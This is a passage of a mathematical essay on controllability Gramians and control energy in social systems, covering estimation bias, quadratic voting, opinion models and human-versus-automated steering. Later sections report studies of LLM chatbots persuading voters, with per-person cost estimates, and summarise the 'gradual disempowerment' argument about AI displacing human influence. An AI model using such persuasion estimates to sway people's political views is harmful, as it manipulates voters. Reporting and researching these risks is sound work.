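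Errors in the record of inputs can have the opposite effect. If the true inputs have a variance of 1 and the recording errors a variance of 0.25, regression shrinks the estimated response to 1/1.25, or 80%, of its true size. The estimate of W then falls to 64% of its true value, and the estimated energy is 56% too high. More data do not correct this bias, but Baggio and colleagues give a correction for when the variance of the recording errors is known.

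### When the model is slightly wrong

Controllability scores, which divide a fixed input budget among the nodes, may be less sensitive to errors in A than the energies are. Yamada and Sato (2026), in *Robustness of controllability scores for stable linear network systems*, proved that in a stable network no node's score changes by more than a constant K times the total error in the link strengths. If two nodes' scores differ by more than twice that limit, their order cannot change. But K depends on the network and covers the worst possible error, so the limit may be too loose to settle a close ranking.

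Yamada and Sato show how to predict the change in every score caused by a particular error, such as one link being weaker than assumed, without repeating the whole optimisation. They tested the method on random networks of 100 nodes. When a link lost 1% of its strength, the median error of the predicted change was below 0.6%. When the link disappeared, the median error was between 22% and 73%, depending on the type of score and the model, and the largest error was 650%. The method therefore suits links whose strength is slightly uncertain, but if a link may not exist, it is better to recalculate the scores with and without it.

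How much an error matters also depends on how the nodes behave. Yamada and Sato compared two models of the same ten-node network. In one, each node's value moves towards its neighbours' values and decays very little on its own, while in the other it decays quickly. Weakening a link changed the volumetric scores 8 to 33 times as much in the model with little decay. A map of the influences between nodes therefore does not show which links most need accurate measurement.

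These guarantees cover only how the budget is divided, not how much the whole budget can achieve. Two estimates of A could give nearly the same scores but very different control energies.

### Nonlinear systems

To apply W to a nonlinear system, researchers usually use a linear approximation of the system near one state. If the approximation is controllable, the real system can be steered in every direction near that state. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026), which studies neural networks whose state changes continuously, applies the same idea along a path. It treats the rank of W along that path as a local indicator that guarantees nothing about distant states.

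Tipping points show how wrong the approximation can be further away. Let x be the share of people who use a new service, and suppose that

x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)(1 − x(t))(x(t) − 0.3) + u(t).

When x is close to zero, about 70% of it persists at each step, so the linear model gives a minimum energy of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for reaching x = 1 with no deadline. But once more than 30% of people use the service, its use spreads by itself. A single push of 0.31, which takes 0.096 units of energy, eventually brings x close to 1. The linear estimate is five times too high because it describes only the region where use of the service declines.

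One remedy is to recalculate the Gramian along the path the system takes. *Scalable iterative Gramian synthesis for control-affine systems* (2026) repeats this calculation until the path and the Gramian are consistent, and demonstrates the method on a brain model with 100 state variables.

A more exact approach, described in Jacquelien Scherpen's *Balancing for nonlinear systems* (1993), replaces the matrix with energy functions. One of them gives the least energy needed to reach each state from rest. In a linear system this function is proportional to x′W⁻¹x, but in a nonlinear system it need not be quadratic. Finding it requires solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space, which Himpe considers infeasible for large systems. A grid with only ten values for each of 20 state variables already has 10²⁰ points.

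Kashima found a way to summarise such a function without calculating it. The method defines L(x) as half the least energy needed to reach x and gives each state the weight e^(−L(x)), so states that take less energy to reach count more. The weighted average of xx′ is a Gramian for the nonlinear system, and it equals W when the system is linear. Unreachable states have zero weight, so they don't affect the average.

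If random noise enters through the same channels as the inputs, this kind of average can be estimated from the system's own fluctuations. Kashima proved that the uncontrolled state then visits each region with a probability that depends on the least expected effort needed to steer there. An observer only has to record the states the system visits and average xx′. The result depends on the strength of the noise, since weak noise keeps the state near the path it would follow without noise or control. The method does not work if the noise enters through other channels. For example, fluctuations in public opinion caused by wars or harvests do not show what an advertiser could achieve.

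### Inputs that change the links

Some inputs change how strongly one part of a system affects another. A platform that decides who sees whose posts acts in this way. The simplest model of such inputs is bilinear, which means that it contains products of inputs and states:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Σⱼ (Fⱼx(t) + Bⱼ)uⱼ(t)

The matrix Fⱼ describes how input j changes the links, and Bⱼ is its direct effect. Zhao and Cortés (2015), in *Gramian-based reachability metrics for bilinear networks*, study the Gramian of this model, which solves an extended Lyapunov equation:

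W = AWA′ + Σⱼ FⱼWFⱼ′ + BB′

For the single room that keeps half its warmth, W is 4/3 with no deadline. A second input, with F = 0.5, changes how much warmth the room keeps but does not heat it. By itself, this input can do nothing from rest because there is no warmth to keep, so its Gramian is zero. With both inputs, W = 0.25W + 0.25W + 1, so W = 2, an increase of 2/3 over the heater alone.

Zhao and Cortés prove that the bilinear Gramian has increasing returns of this kind in general. Each input adds a fixed amount to W in a linear system, but in a bilinear system it adds at least as much when other inputs are already in place as it would without them. Testing link-changing inputs one at a time therefore tends to understate their combined effect.

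The bilinear W gives only a lower bound on energy, and only while the inputs stay within a certain limit. Suppose one input both heats the room and changes how much warmth the room keeps, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + (0.5x(t) + 1)u(t). Two successive inputs of about 12.7 reach 100 with 324 units of energy, because the second input multiplies the effect of the first. W is again 2, so the lower bound would be 100²/2 = 5,000 units.

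Even so, Zhao and Cortés show that large symmetric networks that are hard to control stay hard to control when inputs can alter a fixed number of links. The same is true when one input alters how strongly every node retains its own value, if the input's effect on each node shrinks as the network grows. These results do not cover a program that can strongly alter a large share of the links.

### The dispute over linear measures

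*Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (Jiang and Lai, 2019) argues that linear theory can identify the wrong nodes. Jiang and Lai studied 43 networks of plants and the insects that pollinate them, in which all species can collapse together when the benefits they give each other become too weak. In a nonlinear model of each collapsed network, they held one pollinator's population fixed and gradually strengthened the benefits until all species recovered. They considered a pollinator more important if recovery came earlier. For comparison, they treated each network as linear, randomly generated 1,000 of its smallest sets of drivers, and counted how often each species appeared in them.

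The two rankings mostly ran in opposite directions. Pollinators with many links were the best at restoring the nonlinear network, but they rarely appeared among the linear drivers. Only one network, with just six pollinators, showed a strong positive correlation. In part of a yeast gene network, several genes that could not restore the network appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets.

This is strong evidence against using driver sets to choose where to intervene, but Jiang and Lai did not calculate Gramians. The two rankings could also differ in the same way in a linear system, because a smallest driver set has to make every state reachable and so tends to include nodes that cannot be moved independently through others, whereas restoring a collapsed network requires influence over many other nodes. The brain studies found that, in symmetric networks, the trace of W for a single driver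 tends to be larger for well-connected nodes. It might therefore have agreed with the nonlinear ranking, but it might also have added nothing to a count of links.

*Applications of optimal nonlinear control to a whole-brain network of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators* (2021) tests that possibility more directly. It calculates the best inputs for switching between low and high activity in a nonlinear model of the whole brain and compares them with linear controllability scores. The scores added no information beyond the weighted number of links. The best place for input also depended on the starting state, the direction of the switch and the amount of noise, which the scores don't take into account.

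Jiang and Lai also criticised a linear analysis of the worm *C. elegans*. They found that its sensory neurons cannot control the whole network, and that a muscle cell appears in driver sets almost twice as often as a motor neuron, although signals run from neurons to muscles. Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, who carried out the worm study, had defended it a year earlier in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (2018). They explain that their analysis never required full control. They counted how many independent signals could travel from the sensory neurons to the muscles, and predicted which neurons' removal would reduce that number. When they destroyed such neurons with a laser, the worms' movements changed, which revealed a previously unknown role in movement for one neuron, PDB.

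Towlson and colleagues base their theoretical argument on local controllability near a resting state or a repeating cycle of activity. *Towards a Network Control Theory of Electroconvulsive Therapy Response* (2021) gives the same justification for linear brain models. This argument supports claims about whether small movements are possible, but not energies calculated for large movements such as collapse and recovery. The laser experiment is better evidence, but the predictions it confirmed used only the pattern of links, not the Gramian.

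### What a society lets one measure

Researchers can rarely push a society deliberately, and they can never return it to the same resting state to try again. However, they can cut its history into overlapping windows and treat each as an experimental run, provided they know the state at the start of each window. Baggio and colleagues calculate that this takes up to mT + n independent windows, where m is the number of inputs, T is the number of time steps in the horizon and n is the number of state variables. For five inputs, ten state variables and a horizon of 12 months, that is 70 windows, or almost seven years of monthly data. This assumes that there is no noise and that the links don't change. With noise, the record must be longer, which gives the links more time to change.

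A more serious problem is that most inputs to a society respond to its state. Suppose a region's employment changes by x = u + d, where u is a subsidy and d is everything else. The government predicts d and sets u = −d + e, where e is a part of the subsidy unrelated to the economy, such as an amount set by lottery. If d and e both have a variance of 1, regressing x on u gives an effect of 0.5 instead of 1. The estimate of W is then 0.25 instead of 1, and the estimated energy is four times too high. If the government cancelled every disturbance exactly, employment would never change and the subsidy would seem to have no effect, and more data would not correct either estimate.

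The remedy is to use only the variation in e. In this example, dividing the covariance of x with e by the covariance of u with e gives the true effect of 1. Economists look for natural experiments, in which an input changed for reasons unrelated to the state.

Christina and David Romer did this for interest rates in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004). The US Federal Reserve tends to raise rates when it expects the economy to overheat, which hides the effect of the rate rise. The Romers collected the rate changes the Fed intended at its meetings from 1969 to 1996 and removed the part its forecasts could explain. After an unexplained rise of one percentage point, industrial production fell to about 4% below its expected path over roughly two years.

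Economists call this an impulse response. Its monthly values form one row of C, for one input and one state variable, and the sum of their squares is one diagonal entry of W. If the economy were linear, an unexplained rise of a quarter of a point would lower production by about 1% two years later, and its energy would be 1/16 of a squared percentage point. Spreading the rise over several months would produce the same drop with less energy. But filling in W for a whole economy would require such a response for every input and every variable. The estimate also includes the effects of whatever the Fed did after the initial rise, so it describes the economy together with the Fed's usual reactions.

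Companies that run online platforms can measure the effects of their own inputs much better than campaigners who try to influence the same users. A company can change its ranking program for randomly chosen users, compare them with the rest, and repeat the test thousands of times, while campaigners may have only one campaign to learn from.

Such unequal data can distort a comparison between the two. Suppose a campaign and a ranking program have the same true entry of 0.04 in W for some opinion, with two steps allowed and noise of 0.1. If an analyst measures each push of the campaign once, the noise raises its estimated entry to 0.06 on average. If the analyst measures each push of the program 100 times, its estimate averages 0.0402. The campaign then seems about 50% more capable only because its pushes were measured fewer times, so the analyst must subtract the expected contribution of noise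 from both estimates before comparing them.

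## What squared input means for votes, money and attention

The choice to square the inputs affects the energies calculated from W, even if the response to every input is known exactly. Physics justifies squaring the voltage in a simple circuit, but no such law links the square of a donation, a vote or an hour of canvassing to the burden on the giver. In a social system, squaring is a modelling choice that gives large efforts disproportionate weight.

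Squaring the input is popular mainly because it keeps the mathematics solvable. The slope of u² is 2u, so the conditions for the best plan are linear equations, and one formula, x′W⁻¹x, gives the minimum energy for every target. If the measure were the total input used, a computer could still find the best plan for any given target, but no single matrix would give the minimum for all of them.

### Splitting an effort among many people

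Suppose N people share an effort of size u equally. If their inputs have the same effect and count separately, each contributes u/N, and the energy is

N × (u/N)² = u²/N.

A million people giving one dollar each use a million units of energy, while one person giving a million dollars uses a trillion, a million times as much, even though the recipient gets the same amount of money.

The difference is reasonable when each addition to what a person does requires a greater sacrifice. A volunteer gives up free time for the first hour in a week, but sleep or paid work for the fortieth. A hundred people who each canvass for an hour therefore give up less than one person who canvasses for a hundred hours, although the sacrifice need not rise exactly as the square of the hours.

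The difference in calculated energy is an artefact when splitting an input changes only how it is recorded. If a donor sends the same sum in equal parts from a thousand bank accounts instead of one, the calculated energy falls to a thousandth of its original value. The same happens when one operator uses a program to spread the same posts evenly across a thousand accounts.

Splitting an effort over time can cause the same error. Spending seven dollars a week gives an energy of 49 if the analyst records it weekly, but 7 if the analyst records it as a dollar each day. Dividing each square by the length of its time step, in days, gives 7 in both cases. People have no such natural unit, because an analyst could count accounts, individuals, households or organisations.

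### Limits on total, peak and squared input

Money, votes and attention have different limits. An unspent dollar stays available and can go to any input, so a budget limits the total size of the inputs, |u₁| + |u₂| + …. A voter can cast at most one vote in an election and can't save it for the next, so the limit is on the largest single input, or peak. Votes are also discrete, and election dates are fixed. Attention has a peak limit too, since a person has only so many minutes in a day and can't store unused ones, but it can take any value up to that limit. A limit on the squared size suits efforts that get steadily harder as a person does more, such as volunteering.

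These limits reward numbers differently. Suppose N inputs each raise some outcome by one per unit:

| Limit of 1 on | Best plan | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | any division | 1 |
| Squared size | equal division | √N |
| Peak size | every input at its limit | N |

Sharing a fixed budget among more people does not change the outcome, while adding voters raises it in proportion to their number. If the inputs differ in effectiveness, it is best to put everything into the most effective one under a limit on total input, but to divide the effort in proportion to effectiveness under a limit on the sum of squared inputs.

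The shape of the reachable set also changes. Take the matrices of the two-room flat, but let the state be the average opinions in a near and a far neighbourhood. A team canvasses only the near one, for two weeks, and negative inputs argue for the opposite view. With inputs u(0) and u(1), the final state is

near = 0.5u(0) + u(1), and far = 0.2u(0).

| Limit of 1 on | Reachable set | Largest change (near) | Largest change (far) | Area |
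|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | parallelogram with corners ±(1, 0) and ±(0.5, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Squared size | ellipse: near² − 5·near·far + 31.25·far² ≤ 1 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Peak size | parallelogram with corners ±(1.5, 0.2) and ±(0.5, −0.2) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

If the input is instead one vote at the end of each week (for, against or withheld), the team can reach only nine points: the origin and the eight corners in the table. If only the first week has a vote, it can reach three.

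Which of two targets is harder to reach can depend on how input is limited. Reaching (1.2, 0) takes inputs of 0 and 1.2, and reaching (1.5, 0.2) takes 1 and 1. The second target needs more total input (2 against 1.2) and more squared input (2 against 1.44), but a smaller peak (1 against 1.2). The first would be easier for a team with a tight budget, and the second for a team with a tight weekly limit.

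Control energy still bounds the total input (the sum of the inputs' sizes) and the peak input needed to reach a target. If the target takes at least E units of energy and there are k inputs, counting each time step separately, the smallest total is between √E and √(kE), and the smallest peak is between √(E/k) and √E. For example, changing only the far opinion by one takes 31.25 units with two inputs, so the smallest total is between 5.6 and 7.9 and the smallest peak is between 4.0 and 5.6. The actual minimums are 7.5 and 5. With a million inputs, the upper bound on the total is a thousand times the lower one, so energy is of little use for estimating the money needed to steer a large crowd.

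### Exchange rates between inputs

When inputs differ in kind, adding their squares counts one unit of each equally. Engineers avoid this by using a weighted energy, u′Ru, where R is a matrix of weights. If R is diagonal, with entries r₁, r₂, …, the weighted energy is r₁u₁² + r₂u₂² + …, and the weights set how much each squared input counts relative to the others.

The earlier formulas still hold after a change of variables. Let v = R^(1/2)u, so that u′Ru = v′v. The inputs then act on the state through BR^(−1/2) instead of B, and the Gramian becomes

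W = BR⁻¹B′ + A(BR⁻¹B′)A′ + A²(BR⁻¹B′)(A′)² + …

With a diagonal R, this is the sum of the Gramians of the separate inputs, each divided by its weight.

Suppose a unit of phone calls raises a candidate's support by one point and a unit of leaflets raises it by two. If the weights are 1 for calls and 4 for leaflets, W is 1²/1 + 2²/4 = 2, and a one-point rise takes at least 1/W, or half a unit of energy. The plan that uses the least energy gets half of the rise from each. If both weights were 1, W would be 5 and leaflets would provide four fifths of the rise.

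R also makes W independent of the units chosen for the inputs. If the campaign counts leaflets in units a tenth as large, each unit has a tenth of the effect and a hundredth of the weight, so W is still 2.

Entries off the diagonal describe inputs that draw on the same resource. Let every diagonal entry of R be 1 and every other entry be ρ, a number between 0 and 1. An effort u split equally among N accounts then takes

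u² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

units of energy. If the accounts are independent, ρ is 0 and the formula gives u²/N as before. If they share one resource completely, ρ is 1 and splitting saves nothing. Even slight sharing matters in a large crowd. With a million accounts and ρ = 0.01, splitting reduces the energy about a hundredfold instead of a millionfold.

### Where the weights could come from

Market prices are the obvious source for a weight, but a constant price doesn't determine one. If leaflets cost 10 cents each, 1,000 cost $100 and 2,000 cost $200, whereas a squared cost that is right for 1,000 gives $400 for 2,000. Prices are more useful when they rise with the quantity bought. If an advertiser pays 2 cents for the 10,000th viewer and 4 cents for the 20,000th, the price of the next viewer is 2ru dollars, with r = 0.000001. Real prices usually start above zero, which adds a linear term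 that W can't include.

Budgets give another set of weights. Engineers often set each weight to 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable input, so that using any input to its limit takes one unit of energy. Suppose each of the million small donors could give at most $100 and the large donor could give at most $1 million. The million gifts of one dollar then take 100 units of energy in total and the gift of a million dollars takes one, whereas without weights the large donor needed a million times as much energy as the crowd. These weights measure each gift against what its donor can give, so a gift of a given size takes less energy from a donor with a higher limit.

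An analyst can also ask people how much pay they would want for their effort. If a volunteer would want an extra £10 of hourly pay for each further hour worked in a week, the cost of u hours is about 5u², and r is 5. The analyst can check this answer against behaviour, since the volunteer should choose to work two hours at £20 an hour and four hours at £40. This method measures cost in money, so it gives low weight to the time of people who accept low pay because they are poor.

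### Votes at a quadratic price

In quadratic voting, voters pay the square of the number of votes they buy. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a group that must choose between two options. Each member can buy any number of votes for either side, and the side with more votes wins.

The marginal cost of a vote is then proportional to the number already bought. A voter keeps buying until this cost equals the benefit of one more vote, which is the value they place on winning times the chance that the vote changes the outcome. If that chance is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to the value they place on winning. Each side's vote total is then proportional to the sum of its voters' values, so the side with more to gain overall wins.

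Suppose a new road would be worth $200 to each of four residents and would cost a fifth resident $900. In an ordinary vote, the residents approve it four to one, although the total loss exceeds the total gain by $100. Under quadratic voting, if each resident buys one vote per $100 of value, each supporter pays $4 for two votes and the opponent pays $81 for nine, so the road is rejected nine votes to eight.

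No other price rule has this property, because only the square has a slope that rises linearly. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their values, and the road would be approved by about 57 to 30. With a constant price per vote, each person would buy either none or as many as they could afford.

Lalley and Weyl show that the assumption of equal chances isn't quite true. When one side is clearly ahead, a single person on the losing side with an extreme value may buy enough votes to overturn the result. The probability that such a person exists in a group of N voters is about 1/N, so the expected loss approaches zero as the group grows. "Value" here means willingness to pay, so the wealthy still have an advantage.

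Quadratic voting deliberately gives crowds an advantage. One person pays $10,000 for 100 votes, while 100 people buying one vote each pay $100 in total. But this gives the single buyer a reason to create 99 false identities, so the rule works only if someone checks who is voting. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites earlier work by Weyl showing that the rule is somewhat robust to certain kinds of fraud and collusion.

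Voters can also spend a fixed allowance of credits on several issues instead of paying money. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. The squares of the votes must add up to no more than 100, which is a limit on control energy.

### Effort in models of opinion

Researchers who model opinions also use squared input to measure the effort of changing them. In *U-centrality*, Zheng, Massai and colleagues (2025) study a network in which each person's opinion moves continuously towards those of their neighbours, and every link is equally strong in both directions. They calculate the least energy needed to raise the sum of all opinions from zero to c in time t.

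As in the ring of 100 people who average their opinions, conversations between neighbours never change the sum of their opinions. Changing that sum by c in time t therefore takes energy c²/t if the input enters through any one person, and c²/(nt) if it is spread equally over all n people. The total input is c in both cases, so if the input were advertising bought at a constant price per unit, advertising to everyone would cost the same as advertising to one person.

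Because the energy is the same for every person, Zheng and colleagues rank people by how close the network is to agreement at the deadline, a ranking they call U-centrality. Suppose that, over ten units of time, someone raises the average opinion of three people in a line by one. By their formula, the final opinions are 0.08 away from full agreement if the input enters through the middle person and 0.22 away if it enters at an end. The person with the most links ranks first for very short horizons, but for long horizons the ranking also depends on each person's position in the whole network.

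Models that penalise both effort and distance from a target need a weight to compare the two. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, review models whose cost adds the squared distance between each opinion and the target to ν times the squared input. The weight ν is a positive number, often interpreted by modellers as the cost of advertising, and it corresponds to a matrix R with the same entry, ν, for every person. In their simulation, 100 people listen only to those whose opinions differ from their own by less than 0.2. They split into clusters without control, but converge on the target when each person receives a separate input and ν = 1. The modeller picks ν, so the calculated effort doesn't correspond to an actual advertising bill. Estrada and colleagues also doubt that anyone could always afford a separate input for each person, and suggest giving the same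 input to everyone with similar opinions.

Effort can also mean the number of people someone controls. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2025) models people who each have an opinion and choose one of two actions, such as using a disposable or a reusable cup. Everyone starts with the same action and opinion. The controller fixes the action, the opinion or both for a committed minority and tries to switch everyone else. In one version of the model, a person switches when the average action and the average opinion of those who influence them add up to more than zero.

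Raineri and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient minority is NP-complete. The problem isn't submodular either, so the usual guarantee for adding people one at a time doesn't apply. Counting people suits a campaign that must recruit committed supporters, because each recruit is either committed or not. But it treats everyone as equally hard to recruit, including those who would resist most.

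### What it costs to persuade one person

None of these models uses measured costs. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates of what persuasion costs. Its two experiments, with 10,417 people in total, compared chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements. The issues were college tuition for illegal immigrants, the minimum wage and restroom use by transgender people. The two methods were about equally persuasive. On tuition, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

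Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside an experiment:

| Method | Cost of exposure | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 per view | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid invitations on Meta | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through invitations on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
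| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |

Running the chatbot cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest paid for people's attention.

The estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, because they discount the effect of the video advertisements but not that of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would carry over to real advertising. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects. If the advertisements kept 14% of their effect, they would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person.

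Newer chatbots are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. On tuition, the four models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion and conversations cost the same, the cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third.

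The cost per person persuaded would rise again if the effect were measured over a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for five to ten months after conversations about political issues. The average effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the 13-point effect in the 2025 study also faded to 14%, each person persuaded would cost about $130 to $200 with the chatbot methods in the table.

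Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional canvassers, whom they paid £140 an hour. In text conversations, AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. A ten-minute conversation costs about £23 in wages if a canvasser talks to one person at a time, while the computing for an AI conversation can cost a few cents. Real donors can give more than £1, so the experiment doesn't show how much fundraising earns. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour.

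AI's advantage in these conversations seems to come from a higher peak limit. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. AI beat coached debaters by 4.1 points, but did no better than them when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length.

AI can also hold many conversations at once. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI agents that can exchange texts with thousands of voters a day. But each voter's attention is still limited, and voters may be less willing to give it to a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and UK judged AI outreach more negatively than human outreach when they imagined being contacted. In the 2025 experiments, however, the chatbot's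 effect was the same whether it called itself a human or an AI. Any reluctance to deal with AI may therefore mainly make conversations harder to start.

A squared cost can also be a poor description of spending, as the 2025 estimates show. The survey panel had about 110,000 US users, enough to persuade 5,500 people for $264,000. A squared cost fitted to that figure predicts $28 million for persuading 57,000 people, the number Chen and colleagues estimate Meta advertising could reach. At their prices of $53 to $74 per person persuaded, the cost is $3 million to $4 million. For a small campaign that persuades 55 people, the squared cost is about $26, while the panel price gives $2,640. Within each method, the estimated cost is proportional to the number of people persuaded until no willing listeners remain, so a linear cost with a cap on the number of people fits better.

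The number of claims needed rises much more steeply with the size of the effect on each listener than with the number of listeners. Across the human and AI conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, roughly three times as many as restricted AI (about 12), but its effect was only 4.2 points larger. If that pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take more than 100 claims per conversation, whereas doubling the number of listeners would only double the total number of claims.

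## Comparing human and automated inputs to the same system

People can lose influence over an institution without losing their votes or their money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people act on them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence may weaken gradually, even if no AI system seeks power.

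Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect and measure this loss. They suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They also ask how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence. The share of decisions AI makes can't distinguish the two, since a program that makes 90% of an office's decisions may be carrying out its staff's wishes or thwarting them.

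Comparing steering capacity would be more direct, but none of the works discussed here uses Gramians to compare people and automated systems in a real institution. Engineers have compared attackers with defenders, and a machine's working parts with its faulty ones, and their methods also apply to people and automated systems.

### Splitting the Gramian between two groups

List the human inputs first, so that B = [B_H, B_A]. Multiplying out gives BB′ = B_H B_H′ + B_A B_A′. Every term of W has the form Aᵏ(BB′)(A′)ᵏ, so every term splits in the same way, and

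W = W_H + W_A.

W_H and W_A are the controllability Gramians of the human and automated inputs, each computed with the other group's inputs set to zero. The proof requires that both groups act on the same system matrix A over the same time horizon, and that each input belongs to exactly one group.

Suppose the state of a news site consists of two numbers: how much it publishes about local politics, and how much of that its readers see. Editors mainly influence coverage and a ranking program mainly influences what readers see, so that

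W_H = diag(1, 0.01) and W_A = diag(0.1, 1).

| Measure | Editors | Program | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Determinant | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Energy to change coverage by 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Energy to change what readers see by 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.99 |

Of the measures, only the trace is additive across the editors and the program. The editors' share of it is 1.01/2.11, or 48%, but they need 100 times as much energy as the program to change what readers see.

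The determinant of the joint Gramian is about ten times the sum of the determinants for the human and automated inputs taken separately, because a large determinant requires strength in both directions and each group is strong in only one. Most of the joint determinant comes from combining the two groups, so there is no obvious way to divide it into human and automated shares.

Energies combine somewhat like electrical resistances in parallel. If reaching a target takes E_H units with human inputs alone and E_A with automated inputs alone, the inverse of the joint energy is at least 1/E_H + 1/E_A. On the news site, it equals this sum. In the two-room flat, warming only the far room in two hours takes the tenant 31.25 units and the thermostat program 1, so the inverses add up to 1.03. Together they need 0.79 units, which gives a higher inverse, 1.26, because each can cancel the other's unwanted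 effects on the near room.

The trace share, like the trace itself, depends on the units used to measure the state. If the site counted coverage in units a tenth as large, the editors' share would rise from 48% to 90%.

### Comparing the groups direction by direction

Generalised eigenvalues avoid this dependence on units. They are the numbers μ for which

W_H v = μ W_A v

for some nonzero v, or equivalently the eigenvalues of W_A⁻¹W_H. For every target, the energy the automated inputs need, divided by the energy people need, lies between the smallest μ and the largest. The news site has μ = 10 for coverage and μ = 0.01 for what readers see. The editors therefore need a tenth of the program's energy in one direction and a hundred times its energy in the other.

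The eigenvalues of W_A⁻¹W_H don't depend on the units of the state variables. If an invertible matrix P transforms the state variables, the Gramians become PW_H P′ and PW_A P′, so W_A⁻¹W_H becomes (P′)⁻¹(W_A⁻¹W_H)P′, which has the same eigenvalues.

Generalised eigenvalues can also reveal imbalances that comparing one state variable at a time misses. In the flat, the program needs 31.25 times as much energy as the tenant to warm only the near room. The largest μ, 38.6, is for the state with the near room one degree warmer and the far room 0.08 degrees warmer. Some warmth leaks through the wall anyway, so the tenant needs 0.80 units of energy to reach this state, while the program needs 30.9.

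Dividing the human Gramian W_H by the joint Gramian W gives shares that are also independent of units. These shares are the eigenvalues of W⁻¹W_H, which lie between 0 and 1 and each equal μ/(1 + μ). The editors' share is 91% for coverage and 1% for what readers see. The average of 46% is as misleading as the trace share, so an analyst should report the two shares separately.

The comparison still depends on how the analyst weights the inputs. If the analyst counts a squared unit of human input ten times as heavily as before, W_H falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the news site's μ values become 1 and 0.001. A common weight for all human inputs scales every μ by the same factor, so the editors' advantage in coverage remains 1,000 times their advantage in what readers see. Separate weights for different human inputs would also change the ratios between the μ values.

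### Whether one side can undo the other's changes

Someone who can steer a system from rest can't necessarily undo what others have done to it. Börner and Steinke (2021), in *Measuring LTI System Resilience against Adversarial Disturbances*, measure how well a defender can reverse the work of an attacker. The attacker first drives the system from rest to a state x, which takes at least x′W_att⁻¹x units of energy, where W_att is the attacker's Gramian. The defender, with Gramian W_def, then has a time τ to return the system to rest. Without any input, the system would drift from x to e^(Aτ)x in that time, so the defender has to cancel only this remainder. That takes

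(e^(Aτ)x)′ W_def⁻¹ (e^(Aτ)x)

units. The resilience index is the attacker's energy divided by the defender's, for the state x where this ratio is lowest. It is the smallest generalised eigenvalue of a pair of matrices, and a high value means that the system is hard to disturb compared with the effort of restoring it. Börner and Steinke rearrange the formula so that a computer need not invert W_att, which often has no inverse because an attacker may reach only a few points of a system.

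They tested the index on a model of three pendulums in a row, joined by springs. The attacker pushes the weights and the defender twists the pivots. Each side has 15 seconds, roughly the time constant of the slowest pattern. When both sides had access to all three pendulums, the simulated energies matched the predicted ratio. The index for each combination was:

| Defender's access | Attacker: left | Attacker: middle | Attacker: right | Attacker: all |
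|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6.79 | 1.80 | 6.90 | 1.19 |
| Middle | 0.04 | 6.79 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Right | 6.85 | 1.79 | 6.79 | 1.19 |
| All | 31.32 | 10.95 | 31.63 | 7.32 |

A defender in the middle does very badly against an attacker at either end. Twisting the middle pendulum moves the outer two almost identically, so the defender can hardly correct a difference between them. The value of 0.04 means that undoing the worst disturbance takes 25 times as much energy as causing it. A defender at one end does well against an attacker at the other, despite the distance between them.

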